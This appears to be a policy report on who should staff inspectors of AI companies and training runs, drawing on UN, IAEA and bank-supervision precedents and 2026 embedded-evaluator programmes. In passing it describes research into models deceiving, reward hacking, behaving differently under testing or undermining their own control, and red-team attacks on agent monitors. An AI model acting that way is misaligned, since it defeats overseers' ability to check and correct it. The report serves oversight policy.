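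An official can serve a home government in at least three ways, and the evidence differs for each.

| | UN Secretariat | European Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Obeying instructions from home | US intelligence described a whole system for this among Soviet staff | Experts said they acted mainly for the Commission, but the published questions did not ask about instructions |
| Leaking information | US intelligence alleged routine reporting to Soviet missions | The published questions did not ask about leaks |
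| Sharing a national outlook | The two court cases did not address it | Experts' views of their role varied with their country's attitude to EU powers |

The surveys provide the best evidence on officials' outlook. An official can sincerely reject instructions from home and still find the home country's view of a problem more natural. Hiring experts directly does not remove this influence. The influence does the most harm when a team's members come from countries with similar interests, because nobody is likely to challenge an assumption they all share.

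The surveys offer almost no reassurance about leaks. People can be loyal to an organisation in their daily work and still talk to old colleagues about it, as UNSCOM's managers acknowledged their seconded staff had done. An average loyalty score can also hide a few serious exceptions. Suppose 380 of 400 people score +1, a slight lean towards the host, and 20 score −4 because they serve their governments instead. The average is (380 × 1 − 20 × 4)/400, or 0.75, which still indicates a slight lean towards the host.

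Secrecy depends more on the few disloyal officials than on how loyal officials are on average. If each of *n* team members leaks independently with probability *q*, the chance that at least one leaks is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

| Chance that each person leaks | Team of 10 | Team of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 33% |
| 5% | 40% | 87% |

A team of 40 would probably include someone who leaked, even if 95 per cent of its members were completely discreet. Checks by colleagues from other countries can catch a false finding, but they do not prevent leaks. To protect an inspected party's secrets, an inspectorate has to limit how many people see them.

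## Outside evaluators placed inside AI companies in 2026

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI, two American companies that make leading AI models, let small teams of outside evaluators work inside their offices. These placements are the nearest existing practice to stationing inspectors where AI training runs take place, but they are confined to one country and no treaty requires them. The companies take part voluntarily, choose the evaluators and agree the terms with them. Like seconded experts, the evaluators keep their own employer and go back to it, but that employer is a private research organisation rather than a government.

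### Why evaluators wanted to work inside

Outside evaluators used to test models mostly after they were finished, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is not enough. A model can do serious harm while its developer is still using it internally. Much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. And a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Apollo, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, argued that tests of a final version could not have caught problems like a recent hacking incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because such problems arose much earlier in development.

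An evaluator who sees only the finished model depends on what the company hands over, much as IAEA inspectors in Iraq before 1991 depended on what Iraq declared.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, then pledged to do the same.

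### METR's six people at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had begun work. Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, desks and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment team. It encouraged its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on the same risks.

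This access saves a lot of correspondence. When SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report from outside the company, it received 110 pages of extra material and needed answers to more than 70 further questions over two months.

Anthropic withholds some information from METR's evaluators, including customer data, legally privileged material and the internal design of its models (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). It withholds the design because evaluators also work with its competitors and might leak it by accident. If the design matters to a particular risk, Anthropic can approve an exception. METR also keeps the rest of its staff away from these evaluators' work.

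Anthropic has set out three levels of access for evaluators, and so far only METR has the highest.

| Level | What the evaluator sees | What the evaluator may publish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What Anthropic selects for a narrow study | Only what Anthropic approves |
| 2 | More than at level 1 | Its findings, without approval; Anthropic may require redactions in agreed categories |
| 3 (METR) | Roughly what an employee sees | The same as at level 2 |

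Anthropic cannot block a METR report, but it makes the final decision on whether a passage falls into one of the agreed categories. METR may say publicly how much access it had and whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

### What METR has been able to publish

On 20 October, METR published a review of part of Anthropic's August risk report. The reviewers had started before the new terms, so Anthropic could still have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but it did neither. METR agreed that there was a low risk of a catastrophe caused by misaligned models (ones that act against their developers' intentions). But it thought this was mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and it doubted that Anthropic's methods would reliably have detected a high risk. METR had also seen examples of worrying behaviour that were missing from the public version of Anthropic's report,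 and because of these it rated Anthropic's monitoring as weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR released two more publications on 5 November. In one, it found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). In the other, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. It added that those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

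This time Anthropic used its power to redact METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators could state their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. It said it made the cuts to protect confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR listed the kinds of important evidence it could and could not discuss.

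Anthropic could redact any non-public information from these November publications, whereas its October announcement limited redactions to agreed categories. The November terms may have been broader because the two sides had settled them earlier. Anthropic did not use its veto in October, but in November it used the lesser power of redaction to remove most of the key evidence. A company with such broad redaction rights can let a report be published while leaving readers little to check it against.

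METR separates the team from its other staff, which protects Anthropic's secrets but presumably means that fewer METR colleagues can challenge the team's reasoning. The IAEA also keeps much of its evidence confidential, but its inspectors' colleagues in Vienna can examine that evidence.

Such challenges are especially useful in a field without agreed methods. An inspector who measures uranium can follow an established procedure that another inspector could repeat. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) warned that there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies do not usually make standardised safety claims that an outsider could prove or disprove, so it is premature to talk of "verifying" or "auditing" them. METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust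 the evaluators' judgement as well as their honesty.

### OpenAI's shorter and narrower placements

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It had signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a research organisation) and Goodfire (a company that studies the inner workings of AI models). Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask assessors to delay publication.

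Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026). They will investigate whether models try to undermine the methods OpenAI uses to align and control them, or would try to undermine the alignment and control of their successors. They will examine whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. Apollo insisted on the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work.

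The Transluce placement lasts six weeks. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the narrower task of judging how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (when a model finds a way to score well without doing what its developers wanted).

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, also thought the company was retreating from Altman's pledge, but he praised its choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced it to admit them. OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling a different promise, made in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies agreed to work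 with independent auditors or evaluators.

Short placements can still produce results. In March 2026 a METR employee finished three weeks of attacks on Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents. In October METR published the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, carried out with someone from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. According to METR, both exercises found new weaknesses. But a few weeks suit a defined test better than continuous supervision. A company could postpone a risky experiment until an evaluator on a six-week placement had left, which would be much harder with a permanent team.

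Specialists from these organisations also need less preparation than a new IAEA inspector. METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025, so it can retain what it has learned about the company even when individual evaluators leave. This advantage disappears if Anthropic switches to another evaluator.

### Who pays, and who can end the work

Anthropic requires independent evaluators to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. It would like governments or a fund with many contributors to pay for the evaluators, but neither source of funding exists yet, so it pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for similar work. It has also discussed trying out some placements with METR and other nonprofits, with the evaluators covering their own costs.

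METR can afford to contribute, since it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, but it still relies on AI companies. METR says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have provided access to models and tokens, the units companies use to measure and charge for model use. An evaluator could pay for its own tokens, but it could not buy access to an unreleased model without the developer's consent.

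For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several companies shared unreleased models and approved which non-public details METR could publish. METR said its need for good relations with these companies had shaped the exercise, which allowed a company to drop out quietly.

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answered no. Gyges argued that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few staff for the job, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has given METR.

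The October and November reviews count against part of that criticism, because METR published conclusions that Anthropic is unlikely to have welcomed. They do not answer the point about authority, because METR can embarrass Anthropic by announcing that it has lost access but cannot make the company restore it. When Iran excluded experienced IAEA inspectors, it still had a legal duty to accept others. An AI company that ended a voluntary placement would have no such duty unless its contract created one.

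### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic and Amodei both cite bank supervision as a precedent. Supervisors station examiners inside the largest banks because a bank knows far more about its own risks than outsiders do, and its failure could harm the public. AI companies have a similar advantage in knowledge. The working arrangements also look similar, since examiners have desks at the bank but take instructions from outside it.

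A bank does not choose its examiners and has no legal power to remove them, and the supervisor can order it to change its behaviour, whereas METR can only publish and persuade. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, gets most of its funding from fees on the banks it examines. But the fees are compulsory, so a bank cannot stop paying because it dislikes a finding. The IAEA's regular budget gives its inspectors similar protection, at least formally.

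Even with these powers, examiners can grow too close to the banks they watch. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine what had gone wrong with its supervision. Beim's *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009) described examiners who deferred to banks, relied on their goodwill for information and hesitated to speak up. One supervisor said this capture set in within weeks of starting the job.

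A later dispute raised the same concern. Carmen Segarra, an examiner whom the New York Fed had assigned to Goldman Sachs, said the New York Fed fired her in 2012 for refusing to soften a critical finding about the bank. The New York Fed denied this. In recordings she made secretly, which journalists published in 2014, colleagues discussed how gently to treat Goldman. Beim's interviews and one examiner's recordings cannot show how common the problem was, but both concern officials who had far more legal protection than METR's evaluators.

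Evaluators who hope for a job at the company they inspect have another conflict of interest. US law makes senior examiners wait a year before working for a bank they have recently examined. OpenAI's protocols for its assessors also cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which are normally waits before someone may take a job with the other party. A long wait would limit evaluators' job options more than bank examiners', because only a few companies train the most advanced models and they employ many of the people who understand the work.

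### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also need employees who will talk to them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns or speaking out.

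The three disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety, the Associated Press reported that month. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public accounts do not show who was right. OpenAI could have had good reason to discipline someone who gave an evaluator information it had no permission to see. Korbak could also have been doing what the job required, under rules that were too unclear. OpenAI did not cut METR off. METR published its work on OpenAI's monitoring 13 days later and joined the new programme in November.

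The dispute matters to evaluators whichever account is correct. An employee who sees that colleagues have lost their jobs after contact with METR may decide to answer only the question asked. Evaluators would then miss remarks that could tell them where to look, and might never know it. UNSCOM learned a great deal from Iraqi insiders, but many of them had already defected and so no longer risked losing a job in Iraq by talking.

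Clear written rules on what staff may share would reduce the risk, and OpenAI's November protocols cover discussions with employees. But the company that writes such rules also investigates breaches of them, so employees would be safer if they had a legal right to speak to evaluators and could take complaints of retaliation to an outside body.

### A bill to put government evaluators inside

The SAFE AI Act, a draft before the US Congress, would legally require AI companies to accept government evaluators inside them, rather than relying on the companies' consent. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would oversee the evaluators and could block dangerous models. The draft had one Republican backer in early December 2026, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start, according to the news site Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

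Evaluators with this status would be much closer to bank examiners than METR's team is. The company could not choose them or send them away, and the government would pay them. But they would still be American officials, so China, for example, would have little reason to accept their word that an American company was keeping to an international limit on training runs. A treaty body would need inspectors whom both governments could accept.

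## Staffing options for inspectors of AI training runs and data centres

No international body inspects AI companies yet. Draft treaties to create one cover what inspectors would check in far more detail than who would employ them. The tasks they describe require different skills and give inspectors access to different secrets, so an inspector who counts chips and one who reads a company's training code need not have the same kind of contract.

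### Five tasks for AI inspectors

Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, so most proposals begin with the chips. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes inspectors who would record chip identifiers, compare them with the operator's declared inventory and check tamper-evident seals. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) also propose security cameras to show whether chips leave the building, and think countries could start this work immediately. However, physical inspections are labour-intensive and cannot monitor a site continuously, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

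Inspectors cannot tell what chips are doing by counting them. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe network taps, which would intercept data passing between chips, and sensors, which would record measurements such as power use. Inspectors could then look for discrepancies with the work the operator had declared. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone could identify a training run if a state was trying to disguise it. They are more hopeful about limiting the connections between groups of chips. The chips in a group of 128 could exchange data freely with each other, but their link to the outside would have enough capacity to send text answers and too little to take part in a large training run. Inspectors would then check cables and switches and would not need to read any code.

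The third task is to judge from logs whether a computation was permitted. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and would require approval for runs above 10²². The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt progress towards AI that is much smarter than people at every mental task. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) keeps the same limits.

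Operators would keep a register of what their chips had done, and inspectors would work out how much chip time it left unexplained. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 Nvidia H100 chips would take two years to reach the 10²⁴ limit, or about 280,000 chip-hours. A data centre with 10,000 such chips runs 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Inspectors would have to account for more than 96 per cent of that time to rule out one prohibited run, and an operator could spread a run over several months. Inspectors therefore need to know how much time companies normally lose to failed runs, restarts and idle chips.

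Inspectors would also test finished models for dangerous abilities, though Scher and Thiergart warn that the science of such tests is still in its early stages. Inspectors would also have to confirm that they had the right model. Finally, someone would have to weigh all the evidence and make the formal finding.

| Task | How fast the skill ages (estimates) | What the inspector sees |
|---|---|---|
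| Counting chips and checking seals | Slowly; chips change every few years but the method does not | Where the chips are, how many there are and how the operator guards them |
| Reading power and network records | Over three to five years, as new chips arrive | How heavily a company uses its chips and when it starts large runs |
| Judging logged computations | Within one to two years | Training code and data |
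| Testing models | Within about a year | Abilities of unreleased models, and perhaps ways to misuse them |
| Drawing the formal finding | Slowly; knowledge of past cases adds to it | A summary of everything, with little code |

Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari estimate in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Uppsala University, June 2026) that AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months. AI inspection procedures would therefore need continuous revision, whereas the chemical weapons inspection procedures of 1997 still largely work.

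How quickly inspectors' knowledge goes out of date also depends on what a treaty permits. Scher and colleagues propose banning research that advances general AI and limiting monitored training runs to an approved list of techniques. Inspectors' knowledge would then stay current for longer, although they would still have to recognise a new method disguised as an old one. Baker and colleagues also consider rules that would let companies keep building larger models but require them to test the models before releasing them widely. Inspectors would then have to keep up with the companies.

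Training code is much more sensitive than a chip count, because an inspector can remember an idea and take it to a rival. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a method that saves 30 per cent of the computation represents ln(1/0.7)/ln 3, or 0.32 years (about four months), of progress.

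Technology could keep most inspectors away from such secrets. For example, a verifier could re-run part of a declared computation in a data centre that both sides trust, or test a model on protected hardware that runs only code both sides have approved. The engineers who built and checked that equipment would hold the most sensitive jobs. Scher and Thiergart expect most of these methods to need years of development, but think physical access can often substitute until then. An inspectorate might therefore need many people on site at first and fewer later, so it has a reason not to give all its first recruits long contracts.

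### An inspectorate with 200 posts

A single contract length would suit some of these tasks badly. An inspectorate might have 200 posts, about twice the number of OPCW inspectors. The cost of that would be reasonable, since a rough estimate in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) put the direct cost of inspecting leading AI chips at about the cost of IAEA verification or less, although companies have built many more data centres since.

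The table compares three ways of filling the posts. It uses the turnover model from the earlier OPCW example, in which everyone serves a full term, and assumes that recruits come straight from building or testing AI models.

| Staffing | Departures a year | Average experience as inspectors | Average time away from the field, for staff who judge logs and test models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 direct hires for seven years | 29 | 3.5 years | 3.5 years |
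| 200 secondees for two years | 100 | 1 year | 1 year |
| Core of 120 for twelve years, plus 80 specialists for two and a half years | 10 + 32 = 42 | 4.1 years (core 6, specialists 1.25) | 1.25 years |

If all inspectors serve contracts of the same length, their average inspection experience equals their average time away from building models. Both are zero when a recruit joins and *t* years after *t* years of service. If everyone serves *T* years, both averages are *T*/2, so a longer contract increases them equally.

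A mixed staff avoids this because different people do the tasks that need experience and the tasks that need recent practice. Across all 200 people, average experience and average time away from model-building are still equal, at 4.1 years. But the core staff would count chips, read power records and draw findings, and time away does little harm to that work, while the specialists would judge logs and test models. To keep its specialists equally current, an inspectorate with a single contract length would have to limit everyone to two and a half years, and 80 people would leave each year instead of 42.

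The mixed staff still loses more people each year than the seven-year staff does. Its specialists would also know little about inspection, such as how to preserve evidence or deal with an obstructive host, so they would need to work alongside the core staff.

The figures change if recruits need training before they are useful. If they all trained for six months first, as new IAEA inspectors do, an average of 14 people would be in training at any time with seven-year hires, 50 with secondees and 21 with the mixed staff. The secondees would spend a quarter of their working time in training. If the specialists in the mixed staff needed only three months, because their work was narrower, the number in training would fall from 21 to 13.

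The model is probably too pessimistic about specialists in one respect, because an inspector who read training code from several companies might know more about current practice than an engineer who saw only one company's methods. But reading other people's code is a poor substitute for running large experiments, and inspectors who saw results only through protected equipment would learn much less.

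### What the draft treaties provide

Scher and colleagues' draft would create a Coalition Technical Body under a council that initially has two members, the United States and China. Council members would fund the body's regular budget. Before any training run above 10²² operations could start, inspectors "representing the U.S. and the PRC" would have to be on site and approve the run in writing. Officials of the technical body would test the resulting models.

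Another draft treaty, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives more of the work to an international agency. Article III sets out the agency's structure, Article IX covers embedded auditors and interviews, and Article X covers challenge inspections of suspected sites.

| | Scher and colleagues | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft |
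|---|---|---|
| Auditors placed inside high-risk organisations | The United States and China provide them | The agency provides them |
| Interviews with researchers | The United States and China conduct them | The agency conducts them |
| Challenge inspection team | Inspectors whom the inspected and requesting states both approve | Agency officials whom both states approve |
| Decision to hold a challenge inspection | Consensus of the council | Majority of a 15-member council |
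| Regular budget | Council members pay | All members pay, on a scale derived from the UN's |

Scher and colleagues rely on national inspectors because they expect both governments to insist on checking compliance for themselves. Their technical body would also have to give both governments all the information it received or generated. That weakens one of the usual reasons for hiring inspectors directly, because both governments would receive an inspector's records even if the inspector kept the oath of secrecy. Under the draft, challenge inspectors must also pass on only what is relevant to the agreement, so negotiators would need to decide which information inspectors should never record.

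Scher and colleagues do not specify how the technical body would recruit inspectors, what it would pay them or how long they would serve. They also propose no rules on inspectors' shareholdings or later jobs with AI companies. They leave much of the detail to later annexes. The book's article on its agency sets a four-year term for the Director-General, renewable once, but no terms for other staff. Under both drafts, the council can recall the Director-General. José Bustani's removal from the OPCW shows how a powerful member could use that provision.

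Other proposals affect staffing indirectly. Three of Baker and colleagues' six verification methods depend on people rather than devices: whistleblower programmes, interviews with company staff, and national intelligence. Wider use of interviews would require inspectors who know enough about AI to notice an evasive answer. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes trial inspections designed to protect trade secrets and limited to the largest clusters of chips, so a first inspectorate could be small.

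Krawec's *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (2026) compares the IAEA's tools, not its employment terms, with possible AI equivalents. One equivalent is a confidential inventory of all the hardware in a data centre. Krawec rates this as hard to achieve soon because it needs an international authority that can demand reports. A public database of news, research papers and company announcements would be much easier.

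In Krawec's account of the IAEA's own database, each analyst follows an assigned group of countries and spends between five minutes and an hour a day correcting entries. This is a small task, but it benefits from long service. An analyst who had followed one country's data centres for ten years would be more likely than a newcomer to notice an unusual purchase. In the 200-post example, the work would therefore suit the core staff.

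### How large the pay gap is

Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, compared with $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers who work on the most advanced AI. Three IAEA vacancy notices support the lower part of the inspectors' range. The starting salary plus cost-of-living adjustment is about $86,000 for the *Associate SG Information Analyst (State Declarations)(P2)*, $107,000 for the *Safeguards Inspector (Radioanalyst)(P3)* and $157,000 for the *Senior Inspector(P5)*, which is above the top of the range.

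These IAEA figures are tax-free, which makes the gap smaller than it looks. For someone who would otherwise pay 30 to 40 per cent in tax, $107,000 is worth a taxed salary of about $150,000 to $180,000. The senior inspector's pay is worth about $225,000 to $260,000. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) gives base pay for technical staff at other employers:

| Employer | Base pay for technical staff |
|---|---|
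| EU AI Office, which enforces EU rules on AI models | $52,000–109,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models | $126,000–175,000 |
| METR | $200,000–340,000 |
| Leading AI companies' European offices | $241,000–422,000, with some roles above $724,000 |

The company figures exclude shares, which can be worth more than the salary. IAEA pay is roughly competitive with the UK institute's, and pay for senior inspectors overlaps with pay at METR. An international inspectorate could probably recruit from government institutes and nonprofits at existing UN rates, but it would struggle to recruit senior staff from the companies.

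The UN pay system leaves little room to offer more. The IAEA follows salary scales set by the International Civil Service Commission (ICSC), according to the IAEA's *Conditions of employment for professional staff*. An under-secretary-general, one of the most senior UN officials, has a net base salary of $173,372 in the ICSC's *Salary scale for the Professional and higher categories* for 2026. With a cost-of-living adjustment of about half that amount, as in the IAEA notices, the total would be about $260,000. The commission has since decided to freeze net pay in New York, the base for UN salaries worldwide, during a study that runs until July 2028, according to *ICSC agrees on the changes it will recommend to the General Assembly* by FICSA, a federation of UN staff associations.

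A new treaty body could set its own pay scale or add a supplement for scarce skills. Giving each of the 80 specialists an extra $250,000 a year would cost $20 million, about an eighth of what the IAEA's regular budget supplied for safeguards in 2022. A specialist at the inspector's grade would then receive $357,000 tax-free, comparable to the bottom of the Uppsala range for AI engineers. The specialist would earn more than an under-secretary-general and over three times as much as a core inspector of the same grade, which could cause resentment in a team that must work closely.

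The source of the pay supplement matters as much as its size. If a government or former employer paid it, they would gain the kind of influence over inspectors that donors have over the IAEA's cost-free experts. Inspectors would be best protected from this influence if the body paid the supplement from its regular budget and fixed the amount for the whole contract.

Pay is also only part of the recruitment problem at the EU AI Office. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that recruits had to be EU citizens and that officials felt pressure to balance 27 nationalities. Hiring took several months, and some candidates took other jobs in the meantime. The UK institute can consider people of nearly all nationalities for many technical posts and pays more than the civil service normally does. It had about 90 technical staff by August 2025. A treaty body that combined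 UN pay with six to nine months of recruitment and strict national quotas would repeat the EU office's difficulties on a larger scale.

A strict treaty would change the labour market. Scher and colleagues expect that the research ban they propose could leave AI experts unemployed. They point to the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful work. If companies could no longer train larger models, their engineers might be much more willing to accept inspectors' pay. Under a treaty that allowed development to continue, the inspectorate would have to compete with the companies for staff every year.

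### When a government's secondee works for a company

Many uranium enrichment specialists work for governments or national laboratories, whereas most people who know how to train a leading AI model work for a few companies in the United States and China. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers. They started from published contributor lists for six models, which name 2,708 people in total. Of these, 2,164 (80 per cent) worked on the three American models and the rest on the three Chinese ones. The lists do not give contributors' nationalities.

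Even fewer people can lead such work. David Luan, the head of an Amazon research lab, said in 2025 that there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a very large computing budget to develop a leading model. The mixed inspectorate would need 32 new specialists a year. That is less than 1 per cent of the 5,000 but more than a fifth of Luan's group, so the inspectorate would have to work mostly without the best-known experts.

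Governments could lend UNSCOM people from their own defence establishments, but because of this concentration, Washington or Beijing might have to ask a company for an expert in AI training. The government's secondee would then be an engineer on leave from a competitor of the company under inspection. The government might want to know only whether a rival state was obeying the limits, but the engineer's employer would also want to know how its competitor trained its models.

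The inspectorate could bar specialists from inspecting their former employers. If the 80 specialists came in equal numbers from six developers, about 67 would still be available to inspect any one company. But they would all be inspecting their former employers' competitors. If the inspectorate also excluded competitors in the same country, people from American companies could inspect only Chinese ones, and people from Chinese companies only American ones. The two governments would probably trust those assignments least.

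Teams that include people from rival companies would reduce the risk of a biased judgement, because members could check each other's reasoning. They would not prevent leaks, and protected equipment that shows inspectors only a result would do more for confidentiality. Recruiting from universities, nonprofits and government institutes would avoid many commercial ties, but fewer of those people have managed very large training runs.

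The inspectorate could impose a cooling-off period before specialists join or rejoin an AI company, much as US law imposes one on senior bank examiners. If methods kept improving threefold each year, a one-year wait would remove much of the value of what an inspector remembered, because a method worth four months' progress would probably have been overtaken or independently discovered by then.

The one-year wait would keep inspectors out of the industry for three and a half years instead of two and a half. Many good candidates would refuse the job unless the inspectorate paid them during the wait. Paying 32 leavers $200,000 each would cost $6.4 million a year. The inspectorate would also find it hard to enforce the rule against people it no longer employed. It could pay in instalments and stop if someone broke the rule, but a company could easily offer more. The United States and China would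 need national laws that stopped their companies from hiring former inspectors too soon.

A cooling-off period is hard to combine with secondment, because secondees expect to return to their old jobs immediately. It also rules out a call-up roster of company engineers, who would return to a competitor within weeks of reading the inspected company's code. Rosters would suit university and government experts better, or tasks that reveal little, such as counting chips during a surge of inspections.

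A treaty body would need a broader rule than Anthropic's ban on evaluators owning Anthropic shares. AI companies pay many employees partly in shares, some of which employees receive only after further years of service. If an inspector held $2 million of shares in a company and a finding would change their price by 5 per cent, the inspector would stand to gain or lose $100,000, nearly a year's pay at the IAEA. A finding against a competitor could raise the value of the inspector's shares by a similar amount.

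The simplest rule would require recruits to sell all their shares in AI developers, chip makers and data-centre operators before they start. Shares in a private company can be hard to sell, so the inspectorate might have to require the employer to buy them back at a fixed price. Putting the shares in a trust would not help much, because the inspector would still know which company they were in. If a secondee's employer continued to award them shares during the loan, they would have a conflict of interest that an oath could not remove.

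**Refusals by states.** Both draft treaties would let the inspected state and the requesting state approve the members of a challenge inspection team. The inspected state would have to grant access within 24 hours, leaving no time to negotiate over individual inspectors. The drafts therefore provide for lists of approved inspectors, but they set no limit on refusals. A state could reject every inspector who had trained a large model and accept only those with the skills to count chips, much as Iran rejected the IAEA inspectors who knew the most about enrichment.

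Negotiators could limit how many experts a state may refuse in each speciality. For instance, a state might be free to reject a quarter of the experts in training code without giving a reason, but have to justify any further refusal to the council. Negotiators could also borrow the test-ban treaty's rule that a state cannot remove named inspectors once it has received notice of an inspection. Companies would probably ask for their own right of refusal. Even without one, they could ask their government to object on their behalf, and the inspectorate might never learn the real reason for the objection.

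### If the United States and China inspected each other

Two states can verify an agreement between them without an international inspectorate. Under the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk. Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe how, for 13 years, these inspectors watched every truck that left the gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

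In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues examined 99 verification mechanisms in arms control agreements from 1959 to 2015. States inspected each other under 58 of the 61 bilateral mechanisms. International bodies did the inspecting in 4.9 per cent of bilateral mechanisms and 47.4 per cent of multilateral ones. Andersson Sundén and colleagues, who used the same database, conclude that a multilateral AI treaty would need its own inspectorate.

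The historical pattern supports that conclusion less strongly than the contrast suggests, because states inspected each other under 53 per cent of the multilateral mechanisms. The figures also show what negotiators chose, which may not be what worked best, and several of the mechanisms can come from a single treaty. Chennery and colleagues found a stronger pattern for inspections that follow a challenge. International bodies conducted 9 of the 13, although they were responsible for only 21 per cent of all mechanisms.

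If each side sent its own inspectors, the problem of divided loyalty would largely disappear. American inspectors in China and Chinese inspectors in the United States would work openly for their own governments. Nobody would expect them to be impartial, because each team would need to convince only the government that sent it. Each government could also set its own pay and contract lengths, and could move staff between inspections and other government work, so it would keep their knowledge when a posting ended.

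Inspectors from a rival state would pose a much greater risk to secrets, because they have a duty to report home and a company could not rely on an oath of confidentiality to protect its training code. Votkinsk is only a partial guide, since inspectors there could learn what they needed at the factory gate, whereas the difference between a permitted and a prohibited training run may be visible only in the data centre's records. National inspectors would be easiest to accept for counting chips and checking seals. For logs and models, the two governments would have more reason to insist on equipment that both had examined and that revealed only whether a run had broken the rules.

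Scher and colleagues' draft would give national inspectors more access than this, by having them approve each monitored run and check that its code used only permitted techniques. The draft does not estimate how many runs there would be. If a pair of inspectors, one American and one Chinese, could clear one run a week for 50 weeks a year, 20 pairs would be enough for 1,000 runs. But the number of runs could be much higher than that, because 16 H100 chips can reach the monitoring threshold in about a week.

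Either inspector could withhold approval, and the draft provides no neutral official to break a deadlock. China could delay an American medical model in retaliation for a delay to one of its own. Challenge inspections would need the consensus of a council on which both states sat, so each could veto an inspection of its own territory. The inspectors already stationed at data centres would then be the main protection against cheating, and each government would have a strong reason to send its best people there.

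Mutual inspection becomes impractical as more states join. Counting each direction separately, there are two inspecting relationships between two members, and there would be 90 among ten. The draft avoids this by having American and Chinese inspectors approve monitored runs in every member state. A French university that wanted to train a model above the threshold would have to admit inspectors from both countries, but France would have no inspector of its own at an American or Chinese site.

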